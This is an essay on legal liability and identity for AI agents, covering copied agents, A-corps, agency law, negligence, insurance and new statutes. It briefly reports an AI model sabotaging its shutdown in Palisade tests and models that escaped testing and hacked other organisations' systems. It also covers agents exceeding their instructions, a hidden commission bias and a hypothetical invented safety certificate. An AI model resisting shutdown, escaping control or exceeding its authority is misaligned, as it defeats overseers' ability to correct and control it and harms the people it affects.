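Suppose Marta owns an agent that has $20,000 and sells route plans to haulage firms. Before a busy week, the agent makes a hundred copies of itself, gives each copy $100 and keeps the other $10,000. Copy 37 takes $3,000 in advance from a haulage firm, spends all of it on computing power for plans that turn out to be useless, and shuts down with its original $100 unspent. The firm wants its $3,000 back.

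A court today would probably not treat any of these agents as a debtor, since none is a legal person. It would ask whether Marta owes the money, and if she does, the copying makes no difference. But if the law let agents hold property and owe debts, as some proposals would, the court would have at least three possible debtors.

The obvious agent to hold liable is copy 37, which made the promise. But it has only $100, so the haulage firm would lose $2,900, and other owners would learn to send out copies with almost no money. The court could instead pursue the original agent, which created the copy and has enough money. However, the original and copy 37 had identical memories at the moment of copying, and if the original had divided its money equally, only a label would distinguish it from the copies.

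The court could also hold all 101 agents liable together. They have $20,000 between them, so each would pay about $30 and the haulage firm would recover everything. But people who dealt with the other copies would bear the cost. If twenty copies each ran up a $3,000 debt in the same way, they would owe $60,000, three times what all the agents have, and a customer whose own copy had done nothing wrong might never get its plans.

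A Brazilian court faced a version of this problem in a paternity dispute that Arbel and colleagues cite. A DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support. Joint liability is easier to defend for two men who could have spoken up than for a hundred copies, most of which have no record of copy 37's customer.

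Copying agents makes it harder to tell who owes a debt, even if only people can owe debts. If Marta had lent copies 31 to 40 to a neighbouring business, the haulage firm would need to know which copy took its money to know whom to sue. If all the copies signed with the same credentials, the firm could not work this out from its own records.

### One technical event, three sets of rules

Better logs would solve only part of this. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) uses a small simulation to show that the same technical record can fit quite different answers about who owes what. Sixteen software providers each had a route planner, and the simulation made one exact copy of every planner. Eight customers posted 64 route-planning tasks, with the payment for each set aside in advance, and the tasks competed for four slots of computing power. Gurney and Morstatter ran the simulation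 three times, changing only the institutional meaning of a copy. The last column of the table extends their rules to the haulage firm's claim, which they did not simulate.

| What a copy is | Who owns the copied skill | Who owes the task | Who gets paid | What the haulage firm could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new, independent supplier | The copy | The copy | The copy | $100 |
| Extra capacity under licence | The original provider | A temporary executor with no account | The original provider | Nothing, unless the rules add a claim against the original |
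| A successor in a "lineage" | The successor | The whole lineage jointly | Whichever member does the work | All $3,000, if the other members must make good the failure |

All 64 tasks succeeded in every run, and the planners found the same routes, took the same time and passed the same checks. But the run with independent suppliers ended with 40 economic participants, including the customers, while the run with licences ended with 24, plus 64 short-lived executors that never held an account. The lineage run also ended with 40, but 16 of them were successors that shared duties with their sources. A judge therefore could not work out who owes the haulage firm from a complete log of what Marta's agents did. The judge would also need a rule for what a copy is, preferably one set before the copy takes any orders.

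The simulation could not show which rule works best. No task failed, so no lineage had to cover a member's default. The providers started with empty accounts, so it never mattered that a successor does not inherit its source's balance. Gurney and Morstatter say that the simulation provides no evidence about incentives, efficiency, equilibrium or realism. For example, it does not show whether owners would exploit the independent-supplier rule by sending out copies with no money. They looked for an existing legal counterpart to the lineage and found only partial ones, such as the division of a company. This fits their view that human institutions are only a sample of the possible ones.

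### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a court might want to establish. Thin identity links an AI's action to a responsible person or firm, so it would lead the haulage firm to Marta or her neighbour. Thick identity distinguishes one AI agent from another as a lasting unit with stable goals, so it would settle whether copy 37 is an agent in its own right or part of a larger one.

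Establishing thin identity resembles the checks that banks make on their customers. Much of the work is record-keeping, but anyone who might be liable for an agent has a reason to make it hard to trace. Starting another copy of an agent is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

The case for thick identity is that holding owners responsible is not always enough. If a Walmart employee murders several people, a court may hold Walmart liable for careless hiring or supervision, but often the company could not have known or intervened. The employee could have chosen not to kill, so the law also punishes the employee. Arbel and colleagues argue that the owners of AI agents are in Walmart's position, since watching every decision would cost more than the agent saves. They want the law to be able to penalise the agent itself by taking away resources it needs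 for its goals.

Such a penalty has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, of whom Anna always gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing one deters neither, and Anna may even confess to Betty's crimes to keep Betty free. A court should treat the indifferent twins as two agents and the twins who share goals as one, although there are two bodies in both cases. By the same reasoning, the number of agents in Marta's fleet depends on whether the copies share goals.

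There is little evidence about that. In Palisade Research's shutdown tests, mentioned earlier, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial experiments. It resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Telling models that the computer held their only copy increased resistance among those that already resisted. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. That is possible, but small changes in wording affect language models in many ways, and the tests provide little evidence about whether a model would act to prevent a copy from losing money.

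### How an A-corp works

To provide both kinds of identity, Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. It would work as follows:

1. People form the company and disclose that they own it. A change of owner takes effect only when it enters a public record, as with land.
2. The company gets a unique number and a secret cryptographic key, which goes to an AI manager. Whoever holds the key can sign contracts, spend the company's money and settle its lawsuits.
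3. The manager issues "tokens" with narrower powers to other agents. One agent might be able to inspect a network's settings but not change them, while another can buy things for up to $100.
4. Before dealing with an agent, a seller checks its signature and its limits against a public registry. Web browsers already make similar checks on websites in a fraction of a second.
5. The law treats every act with a valid signature as the company's act. The company cannot object that one of its agents went beyond its role.
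6. A victim sues the company, and a court can take its assets. The owners usually lose only what they invested, although courts could reach further in cases such as fraud.

If Marta put her agent and its $20,000 into an A-corp, copy 37 would hold a token that let it accept orders. The company would owe the haulage firm $3,000 and could pay it. The court would not have to decide which copy was the original or whether copy 37 still existed. This is the proposal's main attraction, but it depends on the company having money. If Marta put in only $100, the firm would have to persuade a court to hold her personally liable for the company's debt.

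Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption of A-corps to be enough, because some people harmed by agents, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, never chose to deal with them. Dishonest agents can also falsely claim to belong to a company, and some buyers prefer not to ask. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that act in public to have an A-corp, and require businesses to check that they do, perhaps starting with risky fields such as finance and health care.

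### Why control of compute might hold an A-corp together

Steps 1 to 6 connect actions to owners, which is thin identity. The more ambitious argument, that A-corps would also create thick identity, starts from what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis: an agent needs resources to pursue any goal, above all the computing power it runs on. If the A-corp owns those resources, its AI manager has a reason to protect them by avoiding fines and by sharing wide powers only with agents that have the same goals.

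In one example, two copies of Claude have different instructions. One must book its user a flight to Istanbul, the other a flight to Copenhagen, and the Istanbul copy holds the key. The Istanbul copy could let the other look up the price of a car to the airport, which serves both goals, and grant it more powers as it gained confidence in the other copy. The Copenhagen copy might accept because it can do nothing without resources.

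Managers will sometimes trust the wrong agent. Two agents with conflicting goals and full access would then race to spend the company's money, and the company would run out of computing power and close. Over time, according to the argument, the surviving A-corps would be those whose agents work toward the same goals. A court could treat each survivor as a single agent and fine it, without knowing how many copies it contained or what their goals were.

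This equilibrium could fail in several ways. The simplest is that the company's owners can take its money. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner has no natural inclination to let an AI spend company funds on goals the owner does not share, and might pay out everything as dividends and close the company. They reply that an owner might let a successful AI use some of the money as a kind of salary. If owners do not, a fine hurts them much more than the AI manager, and the A-corp mainly serves to hold owners responsible. An AI whose task is about to end also has little reason to protect assets it will not need afterward.

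The argument also assumes that agents cannot easily get computing power elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers to prefer dealing with A-corps because an A-corp can be sued. That makes sense for sales on credit, but a seller who is paid first has much less need to sue, and x402 services already demand payment before they deliver. Someone with a powerful computer and a freely available model may not need to buy computing power.

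Copies of a popular model might run thousands of A-corps. If the copies share goals across companies, they are like the devoted twins, and a fine on one company deters little when another gains more than the fine. Arbel and colleagues say their scheme can govern agents that care about their copies, provided the copies are inside the same A-corp, but nothing guarantees that they will be.

Competition removes companies that waste money, but it won't remove a harmful company that is profitable. An A-corp with $20,000 that could steal $1 million and hide it before a court acted would risk only $20,000. Arbel and colleagues list catastrophic one-shot harms and criminals who switch identities among the objections they intend to answer, but they reply only to other objections. They have built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal payoffs change. This supports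 the claim that models can respond to incentives, but it does not test whether a company full of agents would come to behave as a single actor.

### Objections to legal personhood

The A-corp revives an idea that Europe considered and dropped. In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Hundreds of experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter opposing the idea on technical, ethical and legal grounds, and later EU proposals left the idea out. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay adapted from the 2026 book *The Problem of Personhood*, recounts the episode and criticises the reasoning behind newer proposals.

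The essay contrasts two ways of arguing for non-human legal persons. In 1972 the legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed giving trees and rivers standing in court so that people could put their environmental values into practice. Recent advocates of AI personhood argue instead from how AI systems behave. Many rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a machine's behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires, such as a chess computer's desire to win. The essay objects that these advocates move from treating intentions as a useful pretence to claiming that the machine really has them and that people must respect them.

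Arbel and colleagues reply to objections of this kind that they need to assume only that AI agents act as if they pursue goals. They take no position on whether the agents are conscious or deserve moral concern. In this respect the A-corp resembles Stone's rivers, because people would create the legal person for their own ends. The reply answers the moral objection but leaves a practical one, which is that thick identity fails unless AI managers respond to penalties fairly consistently. A river can have standing without responding to penalties because people act for it.

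The comparison with ordinary corporations has a similar weakness. Lawrence Solum, an early writer on legal personhood for AI, rejected the analogy because he thought corporations still depended on the rights and property of human beings. An A-corp has human owners, but it lacks the human directors and staff who might lose their jobs or go to prison in an ordinary company.

Another critic, the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, wants to ban businesses run by algorithms, expecting them to be useful mostly for crime and likely to move to the least regulated countries. Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would help prevent misconduct by AI agents and by the people who use them. To keep businesses from moving to lax countries, they rely on demand from trading partners and on legal requirements for access to the American market and to computing power. This reply depends partly on controlling the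 supply of computing power, so it shares a weakness with the equilibrium argument.

An AI might also behave well until it had enough money to do serious harm, and an A-corp would help it save. Arbel and colleagues respond that courts can find and seize money held openly, and that an agent with a lawful way to advance its goals gains less by going rogue. But a court needs grounds to seize money, and an AI that is still behaving well provides none. A-corps might also come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could tax them and redistribute the proceeds, but this would work only while people keep political control.

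### Registration to a responsible person

The main alternative creates no new legal person. Hadfield and Koh describe a rule under which any AI agent that makes contracts must be registered to an identified person or firm, who is responsible for everything the agent does. The architecture of Blycha and colleagues starts with such a register. All hundred copies would come under Marta's entry, so nobody would have to count them, and all her assets would be available to meet their obligations. For the copies she lent to her neighbour, the register could give each copy its own credential and record who was using it.

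The rule would be stricter than the law for human agents, under which principals normally answer only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. Marta might therefore owe money for something she neither allowed nor could have foreseen. An A-corp would limit her loss to what she invested and leave the haulage firm to bear the rest. Arbel and colleagues object that such identifiers supply only thin identity. It is uncertain whether A-corps could supply more, so the practical choice between the two schemes is largely about who bears losses that nobody could have prevented.

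Existing US law contains parts of both schemes. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which members govern through software, usually on a blockchain. Arbel and colleagues treat these statutes as a precedent for replacing human management with secure software, though they would avoid blockchains because their users are often anonymous. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk that a model will escape human control. Arbel and colleagues note that the law does not specify how to attribute an escape when one system runs as millions of copies.

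On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would allow "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that such a company could sign contracts, hold assets and operate without human shareholders. Its most autonomous form, modelled on a DAO, would still need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

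The bill is part of a wider reform of a 1972 company law. It raised concerns about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs when the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended it before a Senate committee in June, according to *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026). The committee returned to it in August and heard specialists with differing views (*El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, La Prensa, 2026). It had still not become law in late September, when experts interviewed for ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it an unprecedented leap into the void.

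The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that corporate personhood would hand AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration, disclosure and revocable credentials would keep them under control. They concede that Argentina's bill contains none of these. It requires an automated company to declare in its charter that it is automated and to include "Automatizada" in its name, and it makes the company's assets available to people its agents harm. The human representative and promoter partly supply the missing link to a person, at least for the DAO form. But if copy 37 had traded under a false name, the haulage firm would be entitled to compensation without being able to find out which company owed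 it.

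## Delegation and liability: when the owner answers for the agent

Suppose the haulage firm has traced copy 37 to Marta. It must still show that she owes the $3,000, even though she never saw the order. Anyone who trades through an employee, a broker or a ship's captain creates the same problem, and the law of agency developed to deal with it.

Agency law has to protect outsiders as well as principals. Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that if principals could keep their agents' good deals and disown the bad ones, nobody could rely on an agent's word. Suppose an agent makes 100 speculative purchases, and half gain $1,000 each while the other half lose $1,000 each. An owner who could disown the losing purchases would make $50,000 at the sellers' expense.

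### How a principal becomes bound

An agent has actual authority to do whatever it reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said and done. In Desai and Riedl's example, an employer hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and says that it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although the post office would have charged $75. The employer never mentioned a courier or a price, but the assistant could reasonably infer from the urgency that the more expensive service was acceptable, so the employer has to pay. Lawyers call this unstated part of actual authority "implied authority".

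Apparent authority protects outsiders, who cannot see the principal's instructions to the agent. It arises when the principal's words or conduct lead someone to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. The agent's own claim to have authority is not enough. A shop that puts someone behind the till cannot cancel a sale that person made by pointing to a private instruction not to sell.

A principal who learns that an agent has made an unauthorised deal may ratify it, and the law then treats the deal as authorised from the start. The principal must know the important facts and accept the whole deal, and the other side may withdraw before the principal ratifies. Keeping the goods can count as ratification.

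Agents owe duties in return. They must obey lawful instructions, act with care, pass on relevant information and, above all, be loyal, which means putting the principal's interests ahead of their own. Because of the duty of loyalty, the principal doesn't have to list everything the agent must not do. An agent who breaks these duties can lose pay or owe damages, while one who keeps to them can recover expenses from the principal.

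Accidents follow a separate rule, vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for the wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. It covers careless and even forbidden ways of doing the job, but not an employee's private errands. It usually does not cover independent contractors, because the person who hires them does not control how they work.

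### An instruction to make $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, once proposed testing AI by asking it to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Suppose Priya gives an agent $100,000 and tells it only to "go make $1 million". The agent opens an online lamp shop and orders lamps for $60,000. It borrows $400,000 to buy more and hires a second agent, run by an advertising company, to promote them. The second agent invents a safety certificate for the lamps. One lamp overheats and starts a kitchen fire that does $300,000 of damage.

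If the lamp seller were a human manager, Priya would clearly have to pay for the first order, since nobody can run a shop without stock. It is less clear whether she would have to repay the loan. She risked $100,000 and said nothing about debt, but she set a target that no cautious person could reach, so a manager might reasonably have thought that she would accept borrowing. The lender could rely on apparent authority only if Priya had done something to create it, such as introducing the manager as her head of finance. If she found out about the loan and spent the money, she would have ratified the loan. An instruction to make money does not authorise fraud, but she might still be liable for a false certificate that her manager used to sell her lamps.

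Most of these answers depend on what a reasonable person would have understood. Courts know roughly what to expect of shop managers, but they have no similar experience of software. They could ask what a sensible human would have inferred from Priya's instruction or what a well-built agent would have, and the two tests may give different answers. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the related difficulty of establishing what an AI agent knew or ought to have known.

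Ratification is awkward to apply when an agent acts quickly. If the agent makes ten thousand trades a day, Priya sees only a balance. If a court treated keeping the profits as acceptance, she would be bound to deals she had never heard of. But if the court required her to know about a trade in order to ratify it, she could search the records later and reject the losing ones.

The rules on accidents also fit AI agents poorly. An agent that only pursues its task has no private errands, so almost all its conduct would fall within the scope of its work. The distinction between employees and contractors depends on who controls how the work gets done, and here that control is divided. Priya chose the goal, but the developer's training shaped the agent's methods.

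### Whether software can be a legal agent

Lee observes in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that many lawyers find agency law an intuitive guide to AI agents, while many others doubt that it fits. Deborah DeMott, who drafted the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of American agency law, is one of the doubters. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), she calls agentic AI "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and says it is the legal agent of neither. Mik (2026) gives the reasons in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of the article. Agency is a consensual relationship between two persons, and software is not a person. An agent is also liable for the losses it causes, so it needs assets of its own. These reasons apply however independently a program works.

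The *Restatement* took the same position on computer programs in 2006, but it qualified the statement with "at present" and cited only one article in support. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) collects the scholarship on both sides. Some writers reply that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to disregard instructions. Others treat agency as a matter of degree, so the case for applying agency law grows with a program's autonomy.

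The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, reverses that last argument. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so agency law would release owners from liability in the cases where software did something unexpected. If the lender sued Priya, she would want the court to call her software an agent. She could then say that it had exceeded its authority, a defense she would not have if it were a tool, because tools have no authority.

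This supports DeMott's position on contracts, but the law treats accidents differently. The owner of a tool that injures a stranger is usually liable only if the owner was careless, whereas an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness even when the employer was not at fault. Calling the software a tool would therefore make it easier to hold Priya to the loan and harder to make her pay for the kitchen. Mik suggests that if agentic AI is a tool, a court does not need apparent authority to justify the user's liability. That is right for the loan, but Priya would be liable for the fire only if she was careless or the law made her strictly liable.

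DeMott accepts that apparent authority might still help when a company presents software to the public as its representative. Mik is sceptical, because a customer who uses an Amazon shopping bot sees only Amazon and doesn't think of the bot as a separate agent with limited powers. The doctrine is even harder to apply when two AI agents deal with each other, because no person forms a belief about anyone's authority. Signed mandates might fill part of this gap, because a seller's software can check a spending limit without relying on anyone's belief about authority.

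Agency law also treats principals as knowing what their agents know. Suppose Priya's agent had read, among a hundred thousand web pages, one complaint that this model of lamp overheats. If the software were a legal agent, the law might treat her as having known of the danger. DeMott suggests that this rule could simplify litigation over opaque systems. Mik urges caution, because "knowledge" in a neural network's weights is hard to extract and unlike human knowledge. A court could avoid some of the difficulty by counting only documents that the agent retrieved, according to its logs.

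Two decisions fit DeMott's view fairly well. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal considered a chatbot that had wrongly told a bereaved traveller, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected it, and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The decision binds no other court, and the chatbot only answered questions. The airline's argument was also weak even if the chatbot is treated like a human representative, since companies are generally liable for what their representatives tell customers.

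In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, which supplied screening software to employers, alleging that the software discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the claim proceed on the theory that employers had delegated the task of rejecting candidates to Workday, making it their agent. The alleged agent was the company, which has assets, and not its software. The ruling did not decide whether anyone had discriminated, but it shows how a supplier can be liable as well as the business that uses its product.

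### Agency law as a specification for engineers

Desai and Riedl agree with DeMott that software is not a legal agent, but they find agency law useful as a list of harms to avoid. They then ask how engineers can prevent those harms. Much of their answer relies on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. An AI agent that decides to buy a book must still send a shop's API the right product number, address, card details and credentials, and the shop must then get approval from the card company.

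Desai and Riedl give the example of a historian, Marla, who asks an agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a price limit. The agent finds a rare book that two pricing programs have bid up to $24 million, and tries to buy it. The card company declines the payment because it exceeds Marla's credit limit. For smaller mistakes, she can set alerts or dispute the charge later. Desai and Riedl argue that these controls restrain software more reliably than the fear of a lawsuit restrains a human agent.

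The example is convincing for a $24 million book but less so for Priya's $400,000 loan, which a lender might approve. Like any spending cap, a credit limit also allows unwise purchases below it. Desai and Riedl themselves mention that OpenAI's Operator agent bought a journalist a dozen eggs for $31.43 without asking, although it was supposed to ask before making a significant purchase.

Loyalty needs a different solution. Suppose a user sets a limit of $450 for a record player, and the agent pays $350 for one that another shop sells for $300. The agent has obeyed its instructions, but it may have chosen the more expensive shop because its provider earns a commission there. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that a developer can build in this preference through system prompts and tools that the user never sees. Desai and Riedl also cite OpenAI's published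 specification of February 2025, under which its models put the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. An agent that followed a shop's instructions over a customer's would legally be the shop's agent.

Desai and Riedl propose training models to avoid conflicts of interest and to disclose when an AI agent is acting for someone. The law encourages human agents to disclose this by making them personally liable on a contract if they conceal the principal, which gives the other party two people to sue. That threat doesn't work on software with no assets, so either the software must be designed to disclose or sellers must refuse to trade without disclosure. Desai and Riedl also want agents to explain an irreversible step before taking it. That would have helped Priya with the loan, but an owner couldn't read explanations for ten thousand trades a day.

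Kolt also uses agency law as an "analytic lens" to identify problems of information, authority, loyalty and delegation, without applying the law directly to software. Kolt is less confident than Desai and Riedl about existing controls, because rewards may be as ineffective as sanctions and monitoring may fail when software acts unexpectedly. Kolt therefore proposes designing agents to serve society as well as their users, making the agents' operations more visible, and dividing liability among the people who design, operate and use them. Desai and Riedl object that these proposals give engineers no concrete specification and neglect the businesses that make contracts with agents.

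### When one agent hires another

Human agents often delegate. A property manager may hire a letting agent, and if the manager has authority to do so, the letting agent becomes a subagent who can bind the owner. The manager remains responsible to the owner for what the subagent does. Responsibility can pass up the chain because every member is a person or firm that someone can sue.

On DeMott's view of software as an instrumentality, the two programs in Priya's chain are tools, and the only legal parties are their owners, Priya and the advertising company. Their contract and any carelessness of their own would determine who bears the cost of the false certificate. If Priya's agent had instead started a free open-source helper on her account, both tools would be hers. DeMott's approach is simple and works for chains of any length, provided that someone can trace each program to its user. But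 it may leave the victim with nobody to sue if every user took reasonable care.

Desai and Riedl's approach turns the chain into a series of permissions. One API can call another, and each can require credentials and refuse a request. The advertising agent could publish only through accounts it had access to, and could spend only what a payment company approved. These controls would limit the size of the campaign but not catch the false certificate, because permission to publish advertisements doesn't depend on whether they are true.

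Kolt treats delegation as a separate problem and would let several parties share liability. Priya, the advertising company and the developers of both agents might each pay part of the $300,000. This matches how control is divided, but courts or legislators would still have to set the shares, and a dispute among four defendants could take years. The *Towards Agentic AI Governance* survey also reports a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior, who wants agency law to recognise computer programs as agents and considers identifying the principal crucial to liability. Under that approach, Priya's agent could be responsible for the agent it hired, but it would have no money of its own to pay with.

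### Who pays for the fire

The owner of the kitchen has no contract with Priya and cares little about her instructions. The possible claims are as follows:

| Basis of the claim | What the victim must show | Likely defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable kind of harm | Priya, the advertising company or a developer |
| Vicarious liability | A worker did wrong within the scope of the job | An employer, if the law extends the rule to software |
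| Strict liability | The agent's activity caused the harm | Whoever the rule names, perhaps Priya |
| Product liability | A defective product caused the harm | The lamp's maker, and possibly the agent's developer |

Courts judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If a $1,000 independent safety test would remove a 1% chance of a $300,000 fire, it prevents $3,000 of expected harm, and skipping it is careless. The agent skipped the test, but an agent that is not a legal person cannot be negligent. The victim would therefore have to show that Priya was careless in giving the agent $100,000 with no limits, or that the developer was careless in building it.

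Either defendant might reply that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Blycha and colleagues answer that the law requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not the precise way it happens. They cite *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case in which workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him. The defendants were liable because burns were a foreseeable danger of the lamps, even though the explosion was not. Blycha and colleagues argue that since agents are known to exceed their instructions, a particular agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk.

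How far liability for negligence extends depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. The description "a shop may sell a dangerous lamp" suggests a safety test as a precaution. "An AI agent may do something harmful" covers almost everything and suggests no particular precaution, so using it would make liability for negligence nearly strict. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) tries to sort the cases by how people and agents interact. When a person uses an agent purely as a tool, ordinary rules on product defects and warnings apply. When the two plan together, Yao draws on the law's treatment of people who act in concert. Priya's case looks closest to the third type, "autonomous drift", since she took no part in planning the lamp business.

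Strict liability removes the argument about foreseeability and also affects how much people use agents, which negligence mostly does not. Suppose each copy of an agent earns its owner $50 a day and causes an average of $60 of harm, even if the owner takes every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, a careful owner pays nothing and might run 1,000 copies, gaining $50,000 a day while other people lose $60,000. Under strict liability, the owner loses $10 a day on every copy, and so stops. This matters more for software than for human workers because software is so easy to copy. But Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could also discourage useful agents if owners have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

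Product liability holds manufacturers responsible for defective products. A new European Union directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. As Blycha and colleagues note, courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property such as the kitchen, but not purely financial losses, so the lender could not use it. In the United States, Desai and Riedl think it is unclear how well product liability will work for AI, because software companies have often managed to disclaim liability.

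### Owners who cannot pay

A liable defendant may have no money. In a 1986 article, the economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem and showed that, besides leaving victims unpaid, it weakens the incentive to take care.

Suppose a company runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm. A $3,000 test would halve the risk, reducing the expected harm from $10,000 to $5,000, so it is worth paying for. But if the company is strictly liable and has assets of only $50,000, it can lose no more than that. The test would reduce its own expected payments only from $500 to $250, so the company will not buy it. The company would need about $600,000 in assets before it gained from the test.

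A negligence rule does somewhat better here. A company that runs the test has taken reasonable care and owes nothing if harm occurs, so testing removes the whole 1% chance of paying. The company therefore has reason to test once it has about $300,000 at stake, which is still six times its assets.

People and firms have this problem too, but most adults cannot easily get rid of their assets before each risky act. A software owner can set up a company with almost no money, let it run the agents and take out the profits every evening. The same goes for an A-corp, unless the law requires it to hold enough capital or insurance.

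Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy for car drivers. An insurer that covered the whole $1 million would charge at least $10,000 a year without the test and $5,000 with it, so the company would save $5,000 in premiums by spending $3,000 on the test. This works only if the insurer can verify the test. If it cannot, it must charge the same premium either way, and the company loses even the $250 incentive to take care that it had without insurance. Logs could make an agent easier to inspect than a human driver, but an inspection is of little use if the operator can change the model the next day.

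Insurance also relies on accidents being mostly independent. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% annual chance of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $10 million. If all the customers run the same model and a single flaw causes every loss, the average annual cost is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. Insurers could limit how many customers use one model, or buy cover from larger insurers, but both would raise prices.

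A bond is simpler. The operator deposits money in advance, and a victim can claim it even if the operator has vanished. In the example, a bond of $600,000 would restore the incentive to test. It would also exclude a company with only $50,000 whose agent did $20,000 of good a year, more than enough to cover the test and the remaining harm. Insurance would let that company continue. A bond also has to cover every copy of an agent that the operator runs. If a hundred agents share the same $10,000 deposit, it offers each victim much less protection than it seems to.

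### The Roman peculium

Some legal scholars look to ancient Rome for a way to limit the owner's liability. Roman slaves could not own property or be sued, but many ran shops and other businesses. A master could let a slave trade with a fund called the *peculium*. The fund legally belonged to the master, and people who dealt with the slave could sue the master for up to its value. If the fund held 10,000 sesterces and the slave owed a merchant 15,000, the merchant could recover at most 10,000, or less if the slave also owed money to the household, because the master could deduct that debt first.

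The cap had exceptions. A master who had ordered a deal owed the full amount. One who had appointed the slave to manage a business owed all the debts of that business. A master who had profited from a deal beyond the value of the fund owed the profit as well. Money that the master had taken out of the fund in bad faith still counted towards it, so a master could not escape liability by emptying the fund every evening. Slaves could also have slaves of their own, with separate funds, which resembles a chain of agents.

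The legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo has proposed a "digital peculium" for robots and software. Priya's $100,000 might serve as one. Sellers could check the balance before trading, and she would know the most she could lose. The Roman peculium shows that a legal system can attach a limited fund to a trader without making the trader a legal person. But under the Roman exceptions, an owner who told an agent to build a business might well have owed the agent's debts in full.

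Roman slaves differ morally from AI agents in a fundamental way, because they were human beings whom the law treated as property. The peculium helped masters profit from slaves' work, and its usefulness to trade does not justify slavery. Lawyers can copy the accounting without approving of slavery, but they should not describe the history as a neutral experiment in delegation.

Slaves also differed from AI agents in practical ways. They often hoped to buy their freedom with the fund, which gave them strong reasons to protect it. They could not be in two places at once, and local creditors might know them for years. The peculium also dealt with contracts, not injuries. If a slave caused damage, the master had to pay compensation or hand over the slave, but handing over a copy of Priya's software would not compensate the kitchen's owner.

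Later legal inventions also kept people answerable to the law. The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood for AI is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the important question is enforcement.

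### "The AI did it" in statutes and in court

Legislators have begun to rule out the argument that software alone is to blame. A 2024 Utah statute bars companies accused of breaking certain consumer protection laws from arguing in their defense that generative AI made the offending statement. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is broader and bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

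Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability under AB 316, or point to someone else's fault, so the statute does not make anyone strictly liable. Priya could not argue in a Californian court that her agent had acted on its own, but she could argue that no reasonable owner would have expected the fire. Much of the evidence for the two arguments would be the same, so the statute may change how defendants present their cases more than how courts decide them.

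A larger test began in 2026, after experimental models escaped from testing and broke into other organisations' computer systems. In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody was quite sure of the answer. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court over incidents that included such a break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which concerns harm to the community at large.

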